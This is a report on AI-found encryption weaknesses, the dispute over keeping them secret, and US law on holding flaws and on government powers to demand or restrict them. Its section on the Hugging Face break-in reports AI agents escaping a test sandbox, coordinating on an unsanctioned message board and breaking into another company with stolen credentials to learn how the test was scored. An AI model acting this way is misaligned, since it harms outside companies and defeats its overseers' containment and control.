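| December 2 | The NSA, to owners of classified and military systems | AI companies have made discoveries that affect some cryptography in use; owners should speed up the move to post-quantum standards | Which methods the discoveries affect |
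| December 2 | The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | The discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" | The affected methods and the companies' names |
| December 2 | Eight technology companies | They support a faster move | Any detail of the discoveries |
| December 3 | NIST | It remains confident in its post-quantum standards and will set a tighter timetable for retiring older ones | Apparently, the private reports altogether |
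| By December 5 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in use | Which algorithms |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Each found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models; post-quantum standards are unaffected | The affected methods, how the attacks work and when the companies found them |

Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists the eight companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. A cryptographer told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

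In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). The NSA and the other two agencies played down the immediate danger the same day, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two positions. Both could be true if the attacks are still too expensive to carry out but likely to get cheaper, which would fit VandeHei's account. The NSA was also addressing people whose information may have to stay secret for decades.

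The lattice papers added to the confusion. On Monday Anthropic expressed less confidence in structured lattices, and on Wednesday it joined seven other companies in urging a faster move to standards that use them. On Thursday NIST said in a notice that it was confident after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. Soghoian took that research to be the lattice papers. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did not explain until Saturday, in their joint statement, that the withheld weaknesses had nothing to do with those papers. Anthropic's position was consistent, since a theoretical doubt about a new standard matters less than an actual weakness in an old one, but on Wednesday only people who knew about the weakness could see that.

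### Who knew

Anthropic and OpenAI both told US officials what they found, but they haven't said publicly whether they found the same weaknesses. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that the company had received a briefing. The other companies that signed the December 2 statement may have had briefings too, but signing it doesn't prove that they know the details.

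Britain learned of the discovery from the NSA. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, as confirming that the discovery was new and valid. This is the only confirmation so far from outside the United States. It isn't fully independent, because the centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency and a close partner of the NSA.

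Neither the public nor most cryptographers know which methods are weak. Soghoian understands that the experts who do know have sworn to keep quiet, and would risk losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they spoke. As far as outsiders can tell, no other government has had a briefing.

### Guesses and a falling market

The NSA warned operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. It suggested that larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, might work as a stopgap. Within hours, Valsorda published a guess, based on the warning, that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that RSA and a larger curve might be safe for now.

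That reading is reasonable, but the NSA may simply have been enforcing its existing rules. Matishak and Martin point out that the agency had not approved any of the listed methods for national security systems. Its guidance contains no claim that anyone has broken or weakened those methods.

Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, a 256-bit curve used across much of the internet, was broken. He added that cryptographers define "broken" differently from most people. His report supports Valsorda's guess, but it comes from one unnamed person and doesn't include an estimate of how much faster the new attack is.

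Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026) recounts that Prince began with "do not ignore this", then walked his remarks back and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. His briefing gives his advice some weight, but it was a precaution. According to Bloomingbit, the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys. The best guess is therefore that the weakness is in 256-bit elliptic curves, though its size is unknown.

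Others thought the reaction was overblown. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the move to new standards a strategic priority and not an emergency. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

Investors were less calm. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures, so anyone who could derive an owner's private key from the public key could spend that owner's coins. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) gives a low of $50,926 on December 3. James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares attributed much of that day's selling to fears about encryption. Those fears can't explain the whole decline, because bitcoin had already had what Tangermann calls a "brutal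 period" (*Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, 2026).

By December 5 bitcoin's price was about $43,300, another 15% below Thursday's low. It rose briefly to nearly $44,700 that day, according to The Rupture Brief. Anthropic and OpenAI had ruled out an immediate threat to the public, but hadn't said whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics that bitcoin uses.

### The argument over secrecy

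Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' ability to break encryption because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and strengthened the safeguards that stop those models from helping to develop new attacks. If the companies published a practical attack today, criminals could use it at once, while most organizations would need years to replace the affected encryption method. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

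Officials also say the companies should not make such decisions alone. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation with the government essential and reminded the companies of their commitments under a White House accord (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

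This is a good reason to withhold the method of attack, but a weaker reason to withhold the name of the affected algorithm. Attackers can read Valsorda's guess too, and a bank that uses both RSA and elliptic curves has to rely on rumor to decide which to replace first. Google's Project Zero names the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw. Naming an encryption algorithm is riskier, though, because attackers with a confirmed target would have more reason to spend heavily on looking for the attack, and no patch would be coming.

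Soghoian argues that the silence has done harm. People are panicking because they lack solid information, and he fears a rushed upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Hurried changes can take important services offline. He may be underestimating how much people would have panicked if the government had named a widely used algorithm, but they would at least have known what to fix.

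He also objects that outsiders can't examine the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI write that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", and claims about attacks need checking too. Anthropic let outside cryptographers assess its lattice papers before publication, but nobody has published an independent assessment of the withheld findings. The companies' joint statement also lacks a hash commitment, a fingerprint of the secret details that would not reveal them. Anthropic publishes such commitments for its software findings.

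Soghoian's most serious objection concerns the NSA, which both protects American codes and breaks other countries' codes. The agency can benefit from a weakness its targets don't know about, yet the companies consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". Many cryptographers already distrust the NSA, partly because they suspect it of planting a weakness in an earlier standard, Dual_EC.

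Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. If so, an earlier warning could have spared everyone a rushed migration. He offers no evidence that it did, and says that only people with access to classified information could know. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new counts somewhat against the idea, as does VandeHei's report that the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies expected. An agency that wanted to keep exploiting a weakness would have little reason to hurry people into replacing the vulnerable encryption.

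But Soghoian's argument that outsiders should have a say doesn't depend on the NSA having behaved badly this time. He thinks the vulnerabilities equities process, the government's internal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, already favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

Secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately, apparently within months of each other, and a third could do the same. If rivals are six to seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models on hacking tasks, then by about May 2027 they could find weaknesses that the companies knew of in October. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish protecting their own systems around then, and many other organizations will need longer. Rivals could take longer than estimated, though, because the models that made the discoveries are still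 unreleased and skill at hacking is only a rough guide to skill at mathematics.

Geo News reports that the NSA has shown AI companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses, and let the NSA see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

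Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would continue the research, and says "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

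## Legal risks of finding and keeping flaws in other companies' software

No US law makes it illegal simply to know about a flaw in someone else's software. A company's legal risk depends on how it found the flaw and what it does next. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, punishes people who enter computers without permission. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, including programs. Licenses and terms of use often add restrictions.

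| | Open-source code on the developer's machines | A closed program the developer bought | Someone else's live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-hacking law | No problem | No problem on its own machines | A crime to break in on purpose without permission |
| Ban on bypassing locks | No lock to bypass | Exempt for good-faith security research | Exempt only with the operator's permission |
| License or terms of use | Allow study | Often forbid taking the program apart | Often forbid testing |

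### Code on the developer's own machines

Anthropic's list of flaws comes from open-source projects, where the law favors the finder. The company needs nobody's permission to use its own computers, and open-source licenses let anyone copy, study and change the code. Anthropic can also write an exploit and run it against its own copy. Looking for weaknesses in a published encryption method is just as safe under these laws, because the researcher doesn't enter anyone's system.

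The buyer of a closed program usually gets only machine code, so a model has to reverse engineer it, which means working out from that code what the program does. Courts have accepted some of the copying this involves as fair use since *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). But if the vendor has locked the code, for example by encrypting it, the researcher also needs an exemption from the ban on bypassing locks.

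The Librarian of Congress grants such exemptions for three years at a time. The security research exemption, as reproduced by FindLaw, covers programs on lawfully acquired devices. Researchers must work in an environment designed to avoid harm and use what they learn primarily to make such devices or their users safer. An older version excluded anyone whose research broke another law. The current version drops that condition but provides no defense under other laws. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the office's head plans to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for medical device repair. Renewal would extend the security research exemption to October 2030.

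A company that reports the flaws it finds should easily meet the condition about using the results for safety. A company that keeps them only to test its own models might not, though this is a prediction about how a court would read the rule.

The exemption also doesn't cover supplying others with tools for bypassing locks. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains that the Librarian has no power to make exceptions to that part of the law. A general-purpose AI model probably isn't such a tool, because it has many other uses, but a product marketed for unlocking programs could be.

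The exemption doesn't override a license either. Federal appeals courts enforced license terms against reverse engineering in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003) and *Davidson v. Jung* (2005). Breaking a license is not in itself a crime, and a vendor would struggle to prove a loss if the finder only reported a flaw privately. Still, the risk of a lawsuit may be one reason Anthropic's disclosure policy covers closed-source programs only when the company is authorized to test them.

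### Someone else's live system

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had used his valid login to search a police database for personal profit. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the Court ruled 6–3 in his favor because he was allowed into the database, even though his purpose was improper. The Court described the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a system. It did not decide whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can bar entry, or whether a contract can too.

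A company whose model breaks through a password check on someone else's system can't use its good purpose as a defense. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably doesn't apply if the model only sends ordinary requests to a public website, even if doing so breaches the site's terms.

Under the Department of Justice's May 2022 policy on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must have accessed the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, tried to avoid any harm, and used the results primarily for security. Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized.

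The Justice Department's policy on charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) gives defendants no enforceable rights, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that it has no effect on civil suits. A company can sue an intruder who causes it at least $5,000 of loss in a year. The only reliable protection for someone who finds a flaw is the operator's permission, which many companies give in advance through programs that reward people for reporting flaws.

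AI agents also make it harder to decide who accessed the computer. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on an AI shopping assistant made by Perplexity that entered customers' Amazon accounts at their request. It held that the customers had accessed Amazon's computers and that Perplexity probably had not. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the ruling concerned a preliminary order, and that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts the other company's servers directly. The ruling may help a developer whose customer misuses its model, but it is much less useful to one that runs the agents itself.

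### When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards reduced. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes a closed test environment whose only link to the outside was through another company's software. On July 9 the agents found a flaw in that software and reached the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

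OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The researchers had to rely heavily on AI to read the records, and it was often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the outline.

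Finding the flaw in the linking software was probably lawful, since OpenAI ran that software on its own systems. The legal problem began when the agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains that this would have been a crime if a person had knowingly done it. The Justice Department's protection for researchers doesn't cover the break-in, because the agents were not trying to make Hugging Face safer. OpenAI's best defense under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is that no human intended the break-in.

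Lawyers disagree about how far that defense goes, and by August 2026 no court had decided the question. Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI was reckless to test a model skilled at hacking with reduced safeguards and a connection to the outside. They cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld a conviction for releasing a program that copied itself between computers and did damage without further instructions.

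This argument has a gap. The provision it relies on punishes someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage, so recklessness about the damage isn't enough. Morris released his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents.

Alston & Bird also think intent would be hard to prove when an agent does something nobody anticipated. But courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth as having known it, and a company that ignored earlier warnings would be in a weaker position. This matters more for later cases than for the first. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organizations' systems during tests it had mistakenly left connected to the internet, so neither company can now say such an escape is unforeseeable.

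An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order may lead to more prosecutions, but it doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

### The cases that followed

State governments acted first. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama announced a subpoena on August 24.

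California sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. These claims don't require proof that OpenAI intended to hack anyone. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, ignored signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack, and broke its own safety policies. California wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the practices, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has found the same problem, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

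The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the EU's AI law doesn't cover these tests because it exempts research.

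Companies whose systems were breached could sue too. Legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect such suits to depend on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. Reasonable care is hard to define while safety practices are still developing, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Under a California law, a company sued there generally can't escape liability just by showing that its AI acted on its own.

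The agents also downloaded private code and data from Hugging Face. *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026) raises the unsettled question of whether a developer is liable under intellectual property law when its agents take such material.

### Whether a company has to warn anyone

A company that lawfully finds a flaw in another company's software can generally keep quiet about it. US courts distinguish between causing harm and failing to prevent it. Someone who sees that a stranger's brakes are faulty usually has no legal duty to tell the driver, and the same is true of a company that knows about a flaw in software it neither made nor sold. No US federal statute generally requires finders to tell the vendor, although China and some other places require certain companies to report flaws to the government.

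Requiring finders to warn everyone at risk also has a practical drawback, because the warnings would reach attackers too, often before a fix existed. A duty to tell only the vendor would avoid most of that danger, but Congress would probably have to create it.

The general rule has exceptions. Someone who creates a danger must take reasonable care to reduce it, and some relationships also create duties. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), for example, California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. An AI developer has no comparable relationship with strangers who run FreeBSD, but a customer that pays the developer to check software for flaws would have a much stronger claim, usually under the contract.

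A company can also take on a legal duty by starting to help. If it offers to protect others and they rely on the offer, it may be liable for doing the job carelessly. Suppose a maintainer stops scanning a project because an AI developer has promised to report everything it finds there, and the developer then withholds a serious flaw. The maintainer's users could argue that the promise left them worse off. Extending existing law to software flaws in this way is plausible but not settled.

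Even a victim who established a duty could lose, because courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, the kind most hacking victims suffer. A patient injured because an attack shut down a hospital would have a better case than a shop that lost a day's sales.

A company that publishes a disclosure policy could also be accused of deception if it doesn't follow it. The FTC has long treated broken public promises, especially about privacy, as deceptive, and California is making a similar argument about OpenAI's safety promises. But a loosely worded disclosure policy like Anthropic's would be harder to challenge, because missing a deadline that was only an aim doesn't prove deception. A regulator would have a stronger case if a company never intended to follow its policy, or advertised the policy to customers who chose its products because of it. OpenAI's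 statement that its policy creates no contract would be little help against a regulator, which doesn't need a contract to bring a deception case.

### What would change if the list leaked

If thieves stole a developer's list of flaws and used it, victims could argue that the company had added to the danger, rather than merely failed to warn them, by gathering thousands of flaws in one place and guarding them badly. The company could hardly call the theft unforeseeable after the break-ins at Mozilla, Microsoft and F5.

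Victims would still have to prove that the attacker got the flaw from the stolen list. That could be very difficult, because someone else might have found the same flaw independently. When Microsoft studied the 2013 theft from its bug database, it couldn't determine whether attackers had got flaws from the database or elsewhere. Detailed logs, like those Mozilla kept, would help, though they could also strengthen the case against the company that kept them.

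The WannaCry attack used an exploit stolen from the NSA. It set no useful precedent for suing an organization whose exploit is stolen, because the federal government is immune from most lawsuits over its policy choices.

Keeping flaws secret would also become much riskier if someone stole the list of them. A company whose conduct has put others in danger may have to warn them, even if it was not at fault for the theft. But state laws on reporting data breaches mostly cover personal information, such as names combined with Social Security numbers, and a list of software flaws may contain none. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, unless the government allows a delay, as it did for F5 in 2025. That rule protects investors and doesn't require the company to tell each maintainer which flaws the thieves took.

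### Trading on a flaw

A finder can also make money from a flaw without selling it or breaking into anything. In 2016 the security company MedSec found weaknesses in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on share prices falling, instead of telling the manufacturer first. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares and then, on August 25, published a report on the weaknesses. The shares fell about 5% that day. MedSec's pay depended partly on the profits from the trade.

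St. Jude denied the claims and sued both firms for defamation. Researchers at the University of Michigan found some of the evidence inconclusive, because a device working normally could show the same error messages. But in January 2017 the Food and Drug Administration confirmed that attackers could exploit patients' home transmitters, and the manufacturer released a fix. In August the agency announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers. It knew of no patients harmed by an attack.

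The lawsuit never produced a ruling that the trade was illegal. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court held that merely having information that other investors lack doesn't create a duty to share it before trading. A company that finds a flaw through its own lawful research can therefore generally bet against the vendor's shares if it doesn't mislead anyone. By trading, however, it could lose the protections for good-faith research, which require it to use the results primarily for security.

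The law is stricter about information that someone received in confidence. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a person commits fraud by secretly trading on such information in breach of a duty to its source. An AI developer's employee who secretly traded on the company's list of flaws would probably break this rule, as would a developer that secretly traded on flaws a partner had shared in confidence. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a federal appeals court held that a hacker who obtains information by deception and trades on it can commit securities fraud even without owing anyone a duty.

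Securities law doesn't generally require a company to tell investors about weaknesses in other companies' products, but it does forbid misleading them about the company's own business. If a developer that sells shares already knew of a break in the encryption it relies on, it couldn't describe such a break as only a possibility.

The encryption findings that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld are a harder case, because they could move the price of bitcoin as well as shares. Federal commodities law has an anti-fraud rule modeled on the one for securities, and regulators have applied it to bitcoin. Officials and outside cryptographers who promised to keep the findings secret would take a serious legal risk by trading on them. The companies made the discoveries themselves, so they owe no outside source a duty of confidentiality. Unless they had agreed with the government not to trade, the rule against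 misusing confidential information might not stop them from betting against bitcoin before the public warning. There is no public evidence that either company made such a bet.

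## What United States law lets the government demand, restrict or classify

Suppose an American firm's AI model finds a practical attack on a cipher (a method of encryption) that banks and phone makers around the world use. The firm paid for the work itself and has told nobody. US officials might want to get a copy of the attack, have the firm keep it secret, and keep it from other governments, even friendly ones. The government has fairly good legal tools for getting a copy. Its tools for stopping publication are weak, but it has stronger ones for stopping the firm from telling a foreign government privately.

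Courts have never ruled on such a case. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their encryption findings to the government promptly, without any public sign of a legal order. The table lists the main powers and the closest known use of each.

| Power | What triggers it | What it reaches | Closest known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, priority orders | The president judges an order necessary for national defense | Goods and services | Defense purchases, including software |
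| Defense Production Act, information gathering | Running the Act or studying an industry | Records, reports, testimony and premises | A 2023 order that AI developers report test results |
| Subpoenas | An authorized investigation | Existing records and testimony | FTC demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 |
| National security letters | An FBI national security investigation | Customer records, but not messages | Requests to phone and internet companies |
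| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, section 702 | A foreign target abroad | The target's communications | Collection from email providers |
| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application | The invention in the application | Orders to two cipher inventors in 1978 |
| Export Control Reform Act | A transfer to a foreign person or country | Unpublished technology and software | Limits on Anthropic's models in June 2026 |
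| Executive Order 13526 (classification) | An official finds that disclosure would damage national security | Information the government owns, controls or paid others to produce | Contractors' work |
| Atomic Energy Act ("born secret") | The creation of the information | Nuclear weapons and nuclear material | A magazine article in 1979 |

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Presidents use it often. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, reported one such use in October 2026.

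The Defense Production Act's main power to compel companies, in Title I, has two parts. The government can require a company to fill government orders first for something it already sells, and it can make a company accept new contracts or control how the company distributes its goods and services. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the first part is well established, while the government has barely used its power over distribution since the Korean War. He was analyzing the Pentagon's threat to use the Act to get Anthropic's model without the company's limits on military use, but his reasoning also applies to vulnerability findings.

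AI developers sell access to models that search code for flaws, so an agency could demand to be served first. But the firm in the example doesn't sell its secret attack, and Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Some agencies believe they can require companies to supply things they don't ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and it hasn't.

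The Act's definition of "materials" includes technical information, but only if it is ancillary to the use of a product. An attack on someone else's cipher hardly fits that definition. The original Act also let the government requisition property. That power might have fit better, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The Act's information-gathering section is much more useful to an agency that wants a finding. It lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, if this helps administer the Act or study whether industry can support national defense. Officials must first define the purpose of the inquiry and make sure no other agency already has adequate data. Anyone who willfully refuses can face a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026)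 explains that the government must keep the information confidential in most cases.

In 2021 Fischer, Leung and colleagues wrote in *AI Policy Levers* that it was hard to imagine why or how the government would apply the Defense Production Act to AI. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act's information-gathering section to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, including tests of how well a model could find software flaws and write exploits. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

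That same month Mehra (2025) argued in *Executive Orders on AI* that Biden had exceeded the Act, because reports on AI's possible harms had little to do with ensuring the country could produce what it needed for defense. Her objection is weaker for a broken cipher, because the Act defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, which covers computer systems whose failure would debilitate the country's security. An agency would have a good case for demanding the attack if it needed to work out which defense suppliers were exposed, but a much worse one if it only wanted to read foreign messages.

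Both the priority power and the information-gathering power expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them. Legislation printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the date from September 30, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed it in early September. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, but let it lapse for about two months in late 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts but can arguably still place priority orders under old ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

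Congress may also narrow the Act. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000. That is still trivial for a large AI developer, so the threat of prison would matter more.

### Subpoenas, FBI letters and surveillance

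A subpoena orders someone to hand over existing documents or testify. Grand juries issue them in criminal investigations, and regulators and congressional committees issue them for their own inquiries. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a regulator's demand is valid if the regulator has authority over the subject, the demand is specific enough and the information is reasonably relevant. A company can't refuse just because a document contains a trade secret, and unlike an individual, it has no right against self-incrimination.

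The investigation needs a legitimate purpose, however. The NSA has no general power to subpoena private researchers, and a prosecutor can't open a grand jury investigation merely because the NSA wants information. If the FTC were investigating how a developer protects its list of flaws, it could demand documents that describe those flaws. A congressional committee has more freedom, because it can investigate almost anything on which Congress might legislate, and trade secret law doesn't require it to keep what it learns confidential.

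National security letters are of limited use for obtaining or suppressing information about vulnerabilities. The FBI can send one without a judge's approval and can usually forbid the recipient to reveal it. But it can demand only records such as a customer's name, billing details and contacts from an internet company, so it might learn who held an account but not what the model had found. The ban on disclosure covers only the letter, so the company could still publish an attack its model had found.

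Surveillance law could expose a finding indirectly. To wiretap someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must generally show a special court that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent, and an American firm doing its own research is neither. But Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The government can make communications companies help, and in 2024 Congress extended that duty to many other businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores messages.

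Section 702 may well cover an AI developer that stores its customers' conversations. If a researcher in Paris used an American model to find the attack, the NSA might be able to collect the conversation from the developer. The NSA could not use section 702 to target the developer or any American. No case of this kind has become public.

### Secrecy orders and the fight over academic cryptography

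The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 comes closest in US law to a general power to silence inventors. If a defense agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. An inventor who knowingly violates an order can face up to two years in prison. Inventors can claim compensation for damage caused by an order.

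The firm in the example can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent. It would have little reason to apply anyway, since the Supreme Court held in *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972) that a mathematical procedure by itself can't be patented. Fischer and colleagues expected secrecy orders to play a small role in AI, where researchers tend to post their results online almost immediately.

The government used secrecy orders and several other methods to try to restrict cryptography in the late 1970s, when it stopped being mainly the work of intelligence agencies. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University had published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to a professional society for engineers, warning that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings could violate weapons export rules, which then covered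 encryption. The NSA denied telling him to write. That October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself to spare them the legal risk.

In April 1978 the Patent Office imposed secrecy orders on two inventions: an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and a cheap voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners. The inventors protested publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within six months. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that requiring private researchers to get a license before publishing their ideas about cryptography would be unconstitutional.

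In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, that the NSA wanted to fund part of his work. Adleman objected because he feared that the agency would then control what he could publish.

Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a law that would let the agency review papers before publication, but he didn't get one. Instead, a group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended in February 1981 that researchers send papers to the NSA voluntarily. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

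The voluntary system didn't give the NSA lasting control over publication. In 1989 the agency objected to a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's who worked for Xerox. Xerox agreed not to publish it, but someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who put it on the internet.

Voluntary review failed with academics, but it could work much better with AI developers if it were limited to attacks on encryption by the most advanced models. Fischer and colleagues doubted that voluntary review would work for AI because the field was too large and its researchers too attached to openness, which was a fair judgment about AI research in general. The narrower review might involve only three or four companies, and those companies already keep much of their work secret.

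### Export controls

Export law restricts sending certain technology to foreign countries and people. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main statute for civilian technology, and the Commerce Department writes the rules. Showing restricted technology to a foreign employee in the United States also counts as an export, unless the employee is a permanent resident or has certain other protected status.

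Export controls generally don't cover technology that anyone can freely obtain, so publishing a paper normally requires no license. The Commerce Department also exempts vulnerability disclosure from its controls on technology for hacking tools. It defines disclosure as reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them. The department's first draft of the controls, in 2015, had no such exemption, and security researchers complained that they might need a license to tell a foreign company about a bug. The version that took effect in 2022 lets Anthropic report a flaw to a maintainer in Germany but still restricts the sale of exploits to foreign spy agencies.

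It is less clear how export controls apply to an attack on a cipher. The Commerce Department separately controls technology for products that defeat encryption, and the exemption for vulnerability disclosure doesn't clearly apply to those controls. A purely mathematical attack might not count as such technology, but a firm would want to ask the department before sending it abroad.

The government has already used export controls to restrict an AI developer's models. On June 12, 2026, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not quickly check every user's citizenship. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models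 for all customers to comply, though it thought the government's concern didn't justify the order. More than 100 security experts asked the government to lift the order, arguing that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so.

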